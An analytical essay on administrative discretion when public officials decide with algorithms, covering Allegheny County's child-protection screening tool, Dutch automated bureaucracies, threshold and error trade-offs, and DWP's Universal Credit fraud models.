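# Shared judgement: administrative discretion and ethics when officials decide with algorithms

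## Discretion, prediction and the ways of combining them

Administrative discretion is the room that law and policy leave an official to choose among permissible decisions. An official is anyone who decides a person's case for a public body, such as a caseworker, a benefit examiner or a judge setting bail. Many of these officials now consult a computed output when they decide. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes judges consulting risk assessments before trial, child-protection workers consulting a predictive model about which families to investigate, and welfare agencies using algorithms to determine eligibility for benefits. A hybrid decision is one to which both a computed output and an official's judgement contribute.

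A child-protection office makes such a decision each time a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. It has to decide whether to investigate the family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), and since 2016 they have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help them.

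In a summary of the tool's evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the office must investigate every "child protective services" referral, a class that often overlaps with police and medical inquiries. State law lets the county either investigate or dismiss "general protective services" referrals, which include reports of a risk of harm. The model informs decisions about this second group, where staff have discretion.

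The standard legal definition comes from the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980), under which a discretionary power lets an authority choose "from among several legally admissible decisions" the one it finds most appropriate. Discretion therefore has limits, and *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2024) counts it as abuse when an employee decides unlawfully or unethically against the purposes of the job, or resists a policy merely because they disagree with it. *Understanding Discretion*, a thesis chapter on prosecutors, defines discretion as the act of reaching a reasoned decision about what to do, rather than as a space for free choice. The difference matters when officials work with computers, because an official who keeps every legal option but has stopped thinking about them still has discretion under the Council's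 definition but not under the chapter's.

### Why legislators leave it

A legislature could try to remove discretion by writing a rule, such as "investigate whenever a doctor reports a fracture in a child under two", which sets in advance what officials must do when certain facts are present. Or it could write a standard, such as "investigate where a child may be at risk of serious harm", which states the aim and lets officials decide how to apply it. Rules make decisions consistent and predictable, as Green observes, while standards let officials fit decisions to the case.

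In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) gives the classic argument for leaving officials some discretion. Many public jobs involve situations too complicated for programmed instructions; no police officer could carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Officials must also respond to the human side of a case, because the public wants compassion and flexibility from its agencies as well as impartiality. Lipsky adds a more political reason: discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them, which lends legitimacy to the welfare state.

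Discretion also arises from conflict over goals. Legislators who cannot agree often leave the disagreement for the administration to resolve. Lipsky's example is the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the American anti-poverty law, whose framers had different objectives and never reconciled them. Child protection has a built-in conflict between keeping children safe and keeping the state out of family life. The statute leaves this conflict open, so the official who handles a report has to settle it for that family.

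More rules do not reliably mean less discretion, either. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and so often revised that staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to be selective about the rest. When a reform did remove a choice, staff sometimes found ways to keep making it. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, ruled that applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the most vacancies. Employees who wanted to favor certain tenants told them how to qualify as emergencies, read the exceptions generously and lost other people's files. In New York, a drug law imposed a minimum sentence of life imprisonment even on methadone patients who occasionally sold a dose. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, charged them with lesser crimes, and newspaper editorials praised him for it. Anyone who wants to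 abolish or extend discretion has to consider that much the same manoeuvre protected a bias in Boston and tempered an excessive punishment in New York.

### Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats

Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges. His central claim is that their decisions, added together, are the policy. A statute may promise protection to every child at risk, but in practice the policy is how the intake office handles the reports it receives.

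These workers usually face conditions that push them away from the ideal of their profession. Resources are chronically short, and demand grows to meet whatever supply there is. Goals are vague or contradictory, performance is hard to measure, and most clients have nowhere else to go. Lipsky cites an observer who found that one criminal court disposed of 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. People in such jobs develop routines and categories to cope.

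The book's central dilemma is that officials should respond to each person individually but have to do so on a mass basis. Fairness seems to require that they treat everyone alike, yet identical treatment can itself be unfair because people are much more than the few characteristics on a form. Green takes up this "essential paradox" and, following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, adds that there is no objective answer to how much should be governed by rules and how much left to discretion.

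Lipsky built the theory from observation and case studies of American services, mostly of the 1960s and 1970s. He limited its scope, noting that lawyers with four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers with a hundred. Where caseloads are heavy, officials deciding without an algorithm seldom have time to give each case the attention that comparisons with hybrid decisions often assume. Before Allegheny County had its model, staff could look up a family's records but could not efficiently read and make sense of them all, and decisions varied between staff. Agencies turn to algorithms partly because of such problems, hoping for more accurate and consistent decisions at lower cost.

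### Prediction and decision

The model predicts how likely harm is, but the office must decide whether to intervene. Strictly, the Allegheny model predicts a court decision rather than harm. It estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. Removal is the model's target, the recorded outcome that its developers trained it to predict. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". This description is looser, because children also suffer harm that no court hears about.

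Even an exactly correct prediction that a child has a 10 per cent chance of serious harm would not by itself determine what to do. The law may settle the matter whatever the prediction, as it does for referrals that the county must investigate. If it does not, somebody has to make a value judgement, weighing the harm of a needless investigation against the harm of missing a child in danger.

Let *p* be the probability of serious harm, *C* the burden of investigating a family in which no harm would have occurred, and *B* the good that an investigation does where harm would otherwise have occurred. Investigating is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). An office that judges *B* to be nineteen times *C* should investigate at any probability above 5 per cent. If it then learns that its investigations do only half the good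 it had supposed, the cut-off rises to about 9.5 per cent, even though the prediction has not changed. At best the model supplies *p*. The other two quantities come from moral judgement and from knowledge of what investigations achieve, and they vary from family to family.

That knowledge is often limited. Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022) reported that in 2017 the city removed 8.5 children per thousand from their homes, three times New York's rate and four times Chicago's, with no evidence that its children were safer. The committee argued that so many removals overload the agency and make it less likely to find the few children in real danger. Raw comparisons between cities cannot prove this, because cities differ in much besides policy. Removal is also a far more drastic step than investigation. But the committee was asking about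 the effect of acting, which officials cannot learn from a forecast of risk alone.

Better judgements of risk are also of limited use if an office lacks the staff to act on them. Virginia's officials rated a quarter of valid referrals as high or very high risk in 2025 and opened in-home services cases for 31 per cent of the high-risk ones, up from 23 per cent the year before, according to All Virginia News (2026), in *In-home services cases opened for 31% of high-risk CPS referrals...*. The figures do not show whether the other families got other help. Members of a Missouri task force that wants common standards for judging when a child is safe told the Missouri Independent (2026), in *Missouri task force seeks clearer standards for deciding when children are safe*, that such standards could help frontline workers, but that staff shortages and gaps in family services remain.

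### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is in a given case. Allegheny's score runs from 1 to 20 and is not a percentage. A threshold is the score above which the office flags a case or the system proposes a different action. When the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number and preselects an investigation. When the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override either default by departing from the system's recommendation, and they regularly do.

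Any threshold produces errors on both sides, and moving it reduces one kind but increases the other. A false positive is a flagged case in which the target outcome does not occur, and a false negative is an unflagged case in which it does. Which cases count as errors therefore depends on the target. If the target is removal, a flagged child who stays at home is a false positive even if the investigator found a family in real need, and an unflagged child whose suffering stays hidden counts as a correct prediction.

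People also use the same words more loosely for the decision itself, where one of the two errors is much more visible than the other. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) describes thousands of reports that Kentucky officials dismissed, and dozens of children who died or nearly died after an earlier report about them was dismissed. An investigation might not have saved them, but the public will ask why there was none. News outlets rarely cover families who went through a needless investigation.

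Allegheny County set out to reduce both errors. It says that before the model was introduced, its staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Presumably risk here is measured by the model's own score. If so, the figures show how far the staff's decisions differed from the model's scores, but they are less certain evidence of how often the staff were wrong.

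### From the official alone to full automation

There are many ways to combine a computed output with a person's judgement. Six arrangements, in order of increasing automation, cover most of them.

| Arrangement | In a child-protection office | What is left to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Official alone | Staff read the report and the family's records without any computed output. | The official makes the whole choice, within the law. |
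| Score as information | The screen shows a number and proposes nothing. | The official decides how much weight the number deserves and what to do. |
| Recommendation with override | The system proposes "investigate" or "dismiss". | The official accepts the proposal or departs from it. |
| System selects, official examines | The system picks the reports that staff will look at. | The official judges the selected cases and never sees the others. |
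| System drafts, official signs | The system writes the assessment or the letter to the family. | The official checks, corrects or rejects a text that the system composed. |
| Full automation | The system opens or closes the case by itself. | The official has no part in the individual decision. |

Real offices mix these arrangements. In Allegheny County, the score is information when no protocol applies and a recommendation with override when one does. Once the office has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so the people who decide whether to remove a child do so without it. One family's case can pass through two of the six arrangements, so it makes little sense to ask whether the case as a whole was automated. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, distinguishes between partially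 and fully automated decisions, which leaves many different arrangements in the partially automated category.

Goldsmith and Yang, drawing on earlier work by Young and colleagues, would automate tasks that need little discretion, give officials decision support for tasks that need a moderate amount, and use the machine only to supply and simplify data for tasks that need a lot. This is a sensible rough guide, but someone must first sort the tasks, and Lipsky's evidence suggests that they are hard to sort from above. The clerks in his welfare and housing offices had little formal discretion and were closely supervised, so a planner who saw only the job description might well have classed their work as routine. Yet they still influenced who got access to benefits.

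### The values at stake

Whatever the arrangement, administrative ethics makes certain demands of the decision. Legality requires that the office use its power only within the law and for its intended purpose. Equal treatment requires that similar families be treated alike, whoever takes the call. Care for the individual requires attention to this family's particular circumstances. The office should also give reasons that the family can understand and dispute, and somebody must be answerable for the decision, which means having to explain it and correct it if it was wrong.

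Most of this was already in the Council of Europe's 1980 recommendation, long before computers were used to score families. It said authorities should apply their general guidelines consistently while "taking account of the particular circumstances of each case", which makes both sides of Lipsky's dilemma an official duty. It also called for authorities to give reasons when they depart from a guideline to someone's disadvantage, and for a court or another independent body to review whether decisions are lawful. The 2024 handbook adds that machines cannot be held accountable, so decisions made through algorithmic systems should count as decisions made by public officials.

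Efficiency also matters. The 1980 principles include a decision within a reasonable time, which a child in danger needs more than most. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, notes that Italian administrative courts have accepted automated decision-making because it contributes to efficiency and so fits the constitutional principle of sound administration. Conticelli also sees a latent conflict between that efficiency and the individual's legal guarantees. In the intake office, staff may use the minutes a score saves on one report to read the next more closely, or simply to handle more reports.

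## How discretion passes to the people who design the system

When a report reaches the intake staff in Allegheny County, somebody has already decided which scores will put "high-risk protocol" on the screen. The people who make these choices also exercise discretion, although they may never speak to a family. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the standard account of how they became important.

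They describe three kinds of public agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide each case and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through fixed electronic forms, and software does much of the assessing. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff build the system, manage it, or deal with questions and objections from the public.

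### From the counter to the software

The Dutch student grants office went through all three forms. At first, its officials judged for themselves whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. Some telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. Officials also gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

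The office brought in computers in the mid-1960s, mainly to store information and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis attribute what followed to a technical pressure to standardise the steps that come before an automated one. A printed decision needs a template, the template needs categories, and the categories determine which facts the office collects. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then specified the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. A person assessed an application only if the student objected to the decision. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well.

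Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer in the Netherlands could let a driver off with a reprimand, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and the case could finally go before a judge. That year, the country moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and a central agency began sending out fixed fines, mostly based on camera evidence. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this.

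In both cases the legislature rewrote the law and the agency rewrote its software, so the computers alone do not explain the results. The 1986 Act would also have bound officials working on paper, though perhaps nobody would have written such a detailed Act without computers to apply it.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. Such work is easiest to automate when the law has an if/then form, and harder when the law only lists interests that an official must weigh, as child-protection law tends to do. A statistical model partly avoids this problem because its developers fit it to past cases and do not need an if/then rule from the legislature. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health insurance auditing with policing and concluded that artificial intelligence may speed the move to system level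 even in organisations that had resisted it.

Researchers disagree about how far discretion has passed to system designers. *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology* (Luo, 2024), a master's thesis based on a systematic review, calls the shift largely theoretical, with limited empirical support. This seems fair for work that depends heavily on judgement, but too strong for benefits and taxes. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a follow-up to the original article, reports that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year.

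### What designers decide

The Student Finance Act did not settle every question that programmers had to answer to turn it into software. The designers' interpretation of its provisions on travel expenses was the rule in practice until an administrative court rejected it. Lipsky says much the same of front-line routines, and Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats.

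A caseworker decides about one person at a time and can change her mind with the next, whereas a designer decides in advance about a whole class of people without seeing any of them. If somebody had programmed the grants office's view of girls and sewing into a system, that view would have applied to every female student without exception, but a critic could also have found it in the code.

A design choice may be difficult to find later. According to Zouridis and colleagues, even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process in the child benefit and tax systems, because programmers had been adding to old software for years. A design choice can therefore remain in use after everyone has forgotten making it.

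It is also not always clear who made the choice. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers works in a separate building and proposes improvements to management. The developers have no formal power to decide, and a minister or senior manager must approve each new application or link between databases. Zouridis and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the developers steer much of the work, and add that researchers know too little about how engineers, managers and politicians deal with one another. It is therefore unclear how often approval is a real decision.

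### Which tasks suit a machine

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) define "artificial discretion" as the use of artificial intelligence to "augment or automate the exercise of administrative discretion". Software holds no office, however, and McCann (2023) argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that the algorithm is not itself a site of discretion. McCann's concern is that it changes the relationships among the people involved and so reduces their discretion.

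Goldsmith and Yang took their rough guide to automation from Young and colleagues, who sort tasks by how much discretion they need. Issuing a parking ticket needs little, and a machine can do it. A police officer who intervenes in a domestic dispute follows procedures but has many possible responses. Designing a policy is more open still. Young and colleagues also consider how complete and reliable the information is, how serious a mistake would be, how far people disagree about the goal, and who has a stake in the outcome. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, restate this as a distinction between deterministic tasks, in which a few rules are enough to reach an accurate decision, and nondeterministic tasks, in which values conflict or there is too little or too much information for a single best answer. Automation suits deterministic tasks, and it is most worthwhile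 when there are many of them, because a system is expensive to build but cheap to run. Young and colleagues recommend using the machine to support human decisions when a task is less structured, data are scarce or success is hard to define.

They add that automation may also be appropriate when the quality of decisions varies greatly from one official to another. This condition fits awkwardly with the others. Officials may differ because some are careless or prejudiced, in which case a machine could well do better. But they may also differ because the law gives them conflicting aims, such as child safety and family life, and they weigh those aims differently. Automation would make these decisions consistent too, by applying one official's weighting, or a designer's, to every case. An agency would need to know why its staff disagree before treating the disagreement as a defect.

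Suitability also depends on what the machine replaces. Young and colleagues would compare it with an unaided official doing the same task, and judge both on effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. They expect machines to be more efficient wherever they can do the task at all, but admit that nobody knows how much discretion a task must involve before people become more effective. An agency can therefore use their framework to examine a proposed system, but not yet to decide where to stop automating.

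### Six choices made before the case arrives

A predictive tool like Allegheny County's needs a target, the outcome it is built to predict. Developers usually choose it together with the agency's managers, and in doing so they judge what the agency is there to prevent. A model that predicts whether a court will remove a child gives high scores to families like those whose children courts have removed before. A model that predicted hospital treatment for injuries would probably pick out more violence and less neglect, and investigators would visit different families.

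The developers also select the training records, the past cases from which the model learns. Although they may regard this as a technical matter of having enough data, they are accepting the earlier officials' decisions in those records as a standard. Suppose investigators in one district used to seek removal sooner than those elsewhere. If the model uses families' locations, it will score families in that district as riskier. A similar choice can arise without any statistics. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) reports a manager's account of how the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg filmed a caseworker and programmed a software robot from the film. Someone had to choose whose way of working the robot would copy.

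In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, information managers decided which facts the model could use. Elsewhere, developers usually propose the inputs, and managers and lawyers may strike some out. Including a parent's treatment at a public drug clinic might improve the prediction. But it would also expose families who depend on public services more than it exposes families who pay privately, and it might punish a parent for having sought help. Leaving it out protects these families but might mean missing some children. The decision involves accuracy, privacy and equal treatment, and testing cannot determine how much each should count.

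Senior managers usually set the threshold for investigating a family, often taking into account how many investigators they employ. In doing so, they decide how many families it is acceptable to investigate needlessly in order to find one more child in danger.

Managers and screen designers choose the default, the action that follows if the official does nothing. In Allegheny County, an official who disagrees with the preselected action has to make an effort to change it, so when officials are busy, the default makes one kind of error more likely than the other. Trelleborg found approvals much easier to program than refusals, because there are many reasons for refusing and the office has to justify them. An agency that lets software issue only approvals has decided that a mistaken payment is more tolerable than a mistaken refusal that no official reviewed.

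The last choice, which senior management normally makes, is who may override the system and what they must do first. Allegheny County gives this power to supervisors. Another office might give it to the worker who spoke to the caller, thinking she may know things that aren't in the records. The conditions for an override matter as much as who can make one. If staff must write a justification for dismissing a high-scoring report but not for investigating a low-scoring one, the rule pushes them to investigate more, wherever the threshold is set.

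### The price of a lower threshold

Choosing a threshold requires judgement, as an invented example with numbers shows. An office receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern children who will be harmed if nobody intervenes. It investigates every report that the system flags and no others, and its director must choose between two thresholds for flagging.

| | High threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
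|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 200 | 400 | +200 |
| Flagged children who would be harmed | 60 | 85 | +25 |
| Needless investigations | 140 | 315 | +175 |
| Children missed | 40 | 15 | −25 |

Lowering the threshold finds 25 more children but also leads to 175 more needless investigations, or seven for each additional child found. A director who chooses whether to lower it is deciding whether seven is acceptable, unless they keep the high threshold without having calculated the ratio.

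Only one in eight of the 200 additional reports concerned a child who would be harmed, compared with three in ten of the original 200. The high threshold produces an average of about 2.3 needless investigations for each child found, and the lower one about 3.7. A council that saw only those averages might think that lowering the threshold would add fairly few needless investigations. The number needed to find each additional child usually keeps rising as the threshold falls. If a third threshold flagged 600 reports and identified 95 children, finding the last ten would require 190 more needless investigations, or nineteen for each child.

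In the earlier formula, *B* is the good of a useful investigation and *C* is the burden of a needless one. The first reduction is worthwhile if *B* is more than seven times *C*. An office that puts *B* at nineteen times *C* would make that reduction but gain nothing, on balance, from the next.

If the office has staff for only 200 proper investigations, the director cannot really choose the lower threshold, so whoever set the budget has in effect set the threshold too.

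Officials who worked without a score also had thresholds, in that they acted once they were worried enough. Nobody could look these thresholds up, and they presumably varied with the official and the day. A council or a newspaper can at least argue about a single number for the whole office, provided they know about it. Bovens and Zouridis found that there was never an explicit debate in the two Dutch agencies about whether the transformation was desirable.

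They proposed that parliament review how an agency meant to translate new rules into software, and that an audit office or a separate authority inspect the systems in use. Agencies would put their decision trees online so that citizens and interest groups could check them and go to court. Hardship clauses and panels of clients would let agencies consider circumstances that the software left out. These proposals were for programmed rules, which a patient reader can follow. A parent would learn much less from the published code of a predictive model, unless the agency also published the model's target and a table of errors at each threshold it had considered.

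### Does discretion shrink?

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Buffat (2015) reviewed the literature, which was limited at the time, and named two positions: the "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or abolishes front-line discretion, and the "enablement thesis", that it gives front-line workers and citizens more resources for action. The Dutch student grants are a strong case of curtailment, because the officials lost their discretion and later their jobs.

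The evidence is less clear where officials remain. De Boer and Raaphorst surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority and found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had. They expected this loss to explain how inspectors enforced the rules. Automation did make inspectors more legalistic, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain why. Contrary to their prediction, inspectors also took more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that they found no evidence that automation curtailed discretion. Their result on perceived discretion suggests otherwise, although what inspectors feel free to do may differ from what the law allows.

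Social assistance in Sweden is better evidence for enablement. Trelleborg's robot handled 30 per cent of digital applications entirely and 85 per cent at least in part. Caseworkers said they had more time for appeals, complicated cases and drawing up plans with applicants to help them find work. In *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, Svensson reports from similar interviews in five Swedish municipalities that automation could leave more time for meeting clients and that caseworkers experienced their use of discretion as more secure.

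But Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen also found that the Trelleborg caseworkers' role as decision-makers had diminished. They had less say over who received money and more time to help people become self-supporting. Whether this is a gain in discretion depends on whether one gives more weight to decisions about payments or to decisions about how to help, and an applicant who needs money for rent might disagree with a caseworker about that. The study has no interviews with applicants, as its eleven local interviews were with politicians, managers and caseworkers. The town was also promoting its model to other municipalities, which gave its managers some reason to speak well of it.

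Danish practice suggests that the law strongly affects how much discretion officials keep. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied illness benefits, farm subsidies, property valuation and a programme to return people to work after long illness. In the first three areas, software made 70 to 80 per cent of decisions without any official. Complex cases went to staff with suggested steps, and the cases then returned to the software. In the work programme, officials handled every case because they had to assess what each person was capable of.

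Officials can also keep discretion that a system doesn't record. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) discusses an earlier Dutch study of subsidies, in which the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. A manager who relied on the system might wrongly conclude that the social workers no longer used discretion.

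Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation, rather than simply curtailing or enabling it, and that discretion need not reduce accountability. Some discretion can also pass back from designers to officials. In the Valencia region of Spain, an early-warning system called SALER looks for irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants may interpret or override its alerts, and they tell the IT staff how to refine the risk indicators. In two Swedish municipalities, caseworkers helped developers adjust the automated rules.

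Their larger proposal, "accountable discretion", would give officials more freedom to judge and use technology to make each judgement traceable. In the Vital City essay *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, recalls a restaurant owner in Queens whom health inspectors fined for leaving mozzarella out of the refrigerator while he made pizzas. An inspector with the kitchen's history on a screen could see that this was the first problem in an otherwise clean kitchen and give a warning instead. A supervisor could see which inspectors gave twice as many warnings as their peers in similar neighbourhoods and ask them why.

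This is plausible, but AI is not enough on its own. Its information can help officials use discretion well, but a legislator or manager has to grant them that discretion. The inspector can give a warning only if the rules allow one, and Goldsmith pairs the technology with new civil service and management rules. The evidence is also limited, since the journal article is mainly conceptual and uses its cases as illustrations.

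Traceability may also narrow the freedom that it is supposed to justify. Goldsmith and Yang describe officers of Brazil's environmental police whose commanders could follow their patrols on digital dashboards. The officers reported that the dashboards led them to give more priority to things the system measured, such as the frequency of patrols, and less to their own reading of the situation. An official in that position may keep every legal option but feel safe using only those that look good on the dashboard, so whoever chose its indicators has influenced the patrols without giving an order.

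## When the system chooses which cases an official examines

Some systems choose only which cases an official examines and leave the decision to the official. One well-documented example is in Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to look for fraud in these requests.

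The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. DWP trains the model on records of past claims. The model scores each new request for the likelihood of fraud or error. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP pauses payment until the caseworker responds. The caseworker examines all the relevant information and approves or rejects the request. DWP then adds the result to the model's training data.

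The people who built the model and set its threshold decide whom the caseworker investigates. She may decide every flagged request as she sees fit, so if the model flags ten honest people in a row, she can approve all ten. But by then they have already had to find and send extra evidence, and she cannot instead examine a request that DWP paid automatically.

DWP takes some care to keep caseworkers' judgement independent. It removes the risk score, mixes in a control group of other requests, and does not tell caseworkers whether a referral came from the model. This should limit the over-reliance on risk scores that *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes among fraud examiners. The median delay to payment was one day compared with automatic approval, although a median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

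### Errors turn up where officials look

Using the results as training data creates a problem, because an office finds errors only in the cases it examines. Suppose an office has 1,000 claims in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south, and 10 per cent are wrong in each. Out of habit it checks 300 northern claims and 100 southern ones, chosen at random within each district, and finds 30 errors in the north and 10 in the south. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, they get an error rate of 3 per cent in the north and 1 per cent in the south. The model then ranks northern claims as riskier, so the office moves all 400 checks to the north, where it finds 40 errors. It finds none in the south. The new data seem to confirm the model, although the two districts have the same error rate.

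Developers could avoid this mistake by training only on checked claims, which would show 10 per cent in both districts. That works here because the office chose claims at random within each district. In practice, officials tend to pick claims that look suspicious, so the checked claims differ from the rest. And once the office stops checking claims in the south, it gets no new data from there.

When the model flags a correct claim, an official discovers the error and records it, but usually nobody notices when the model passes a wrong claim. That claim may then enter the training data as correct.

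In 2024-25 DWP recorded £1.35 billion of new Universal Credit overpayments in specific claims, but it estimated that all such overpayments that year came to £6.35 billion, according to the National Audit Office. The two figures do not cover exactly the same overpayments, since some of the recorded debts may have built up in earlier years. Still, a model that learned only from the recorded overpayments would learn from a small and probably unrepresentative part of the problem.

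### What a random sample corrects

Officials can estimate how many errors the system misses by examining a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose the system flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and officials find errors in 300 of them. The office knows that 30 per cent of the flags were right, but it doesn't know how many errors the system missed. Officials then check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random and find errors in 15, or 5 per cent. Applying that rate to all 9,000 suggests that the system missed about 450 errors. It therefore caught 300 of about 750 errors, or 40 per cent.

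With so small a sample, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 230 to 670. A larger sample would narrow the range but take more staff time. When the developers retrain the model, they should also count each sampled claim 30 times, or the flagged claims will dominate the data again.

DWP's control group allows such a comparison. The department found its advances model about three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk, which it could not have known from the flagged requests alone. DWP also uses random samples for its national estimates. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that specially trained staff reviewed 3,998 Universal Credit claims for the latest estimate, about 0.07 per cent of claimants, and that such a sample covers both detected and undetected fraud and error.

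Random sampling avoids bias in which cases are chosen, but reviewers can still misjudge them. If a claimant in DWP's sample does not send the evidence and the claim ends, the statisticians assume fraud and look again after four months. Until recently, they could not drop that assumption for Universal Credit claimants who returned, because DWP restarted their payments without further checks. DWP now checks the outstanding evidence first, and this change reduced the fraud estimate for 2024-25 by £130 million. A model trained on the old labels would partly have learned to find people who are bad at sending in documents.

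Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects. An office can defend this if the sample is small and the check is mild, because without random checks it cannot tell whether its other checks fall on the right people. It would be much harder to defend stopping somebody's rent money to get better statistics.

### The test on Universal Credit reviews

In November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warn that the model may disadvantage some claimants.

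The test concerns Targeted Case Review, a programme that DWP began in 2022 to find incorrect payments. In 2025 the programme still chose its cases by simple business rules or at random. An agent looks over the selected claim and asks the claimant, usually online, to provide evidence within two weeks. The agent then interviews the claimant by telephone and either closes the review, corrects the claim or, if there are signs of fraud, refers it to the counter-fraud team.

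This last step helps to explain a statement DWP made to Parliament a few weeks before the news of the test. An MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave none of the figures. The statement is compatible with the test because a review is not a fraud investigation, although it can lead to one. But an MP who read only the answer would not learn that a model might select who enters the process.

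Selection alone does not stop payment, but an agent may suspend payments to claimants who miss the two-week deadline. Agents can also send reminders or pause a review, for instance when someone is in hospital. Stevens notes in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that claimants have no right to appeal against a suspension. Their only legal remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the department acted lawfully. They can appeal once DWP has decided on their entitlement, but by then they may have gone without money for some time.

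An earlier programme shows how many people this can affect. By February 2022 DWP had suspended 174,000 claims under its Risk Review Process, and the responsible team had lifted only 5,346 of the suspensions, according to *Risky business DWP fraud reviews* by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). The other claims were not necessarily fraudulent, because some claimants may have given up or failed to reply.

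It is also unclear how well the reviews have selected cases. Stevens reports that 32 per cent of the early ones found an error, similar to the rate in DWP's random samples. In 2024-25 the reviews found errors in 20 per cent of cases and the random sample in 24 per cent. DWP objects that the figures are hardly comparable, because its random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for expensive ones. This is reasonable, but it means the department should compare money found per review with money found per random check. The National Audit Office gives only the first of these figures. By March 2025, 1.15 million reviews had saved an estimated £581 million, or about £505 each, and the programme had cost about £358 million.

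Universal Credit overpayments have since fallen from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent of spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), mostly because fraud over earnings fell. The reviews may have contributed, but so may the department's other controls.

Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and raised significant questions about whether the process can stay fair as it expands to millions of people. One recent case suggests how repeated selection can harm a claimant. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose doctor had told DWP that she was a suicide risk. After a review that lasted almost a year, the department began another within three months,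 although it is supposed to wait six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and opened another in November, again too early. There is no evidence that a model selected her, but her selection for the last review set off a severe panic attack that a kinder agent could not have prevented.

### Finding errors in food stamps

American states have begun to use similar systems for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, which helps roughly 36 million people buy food. A new law gives them a strong financial motive. The federal government used to pay for all the benefits, but most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the cost. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions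 of dollars on untested systems in response.

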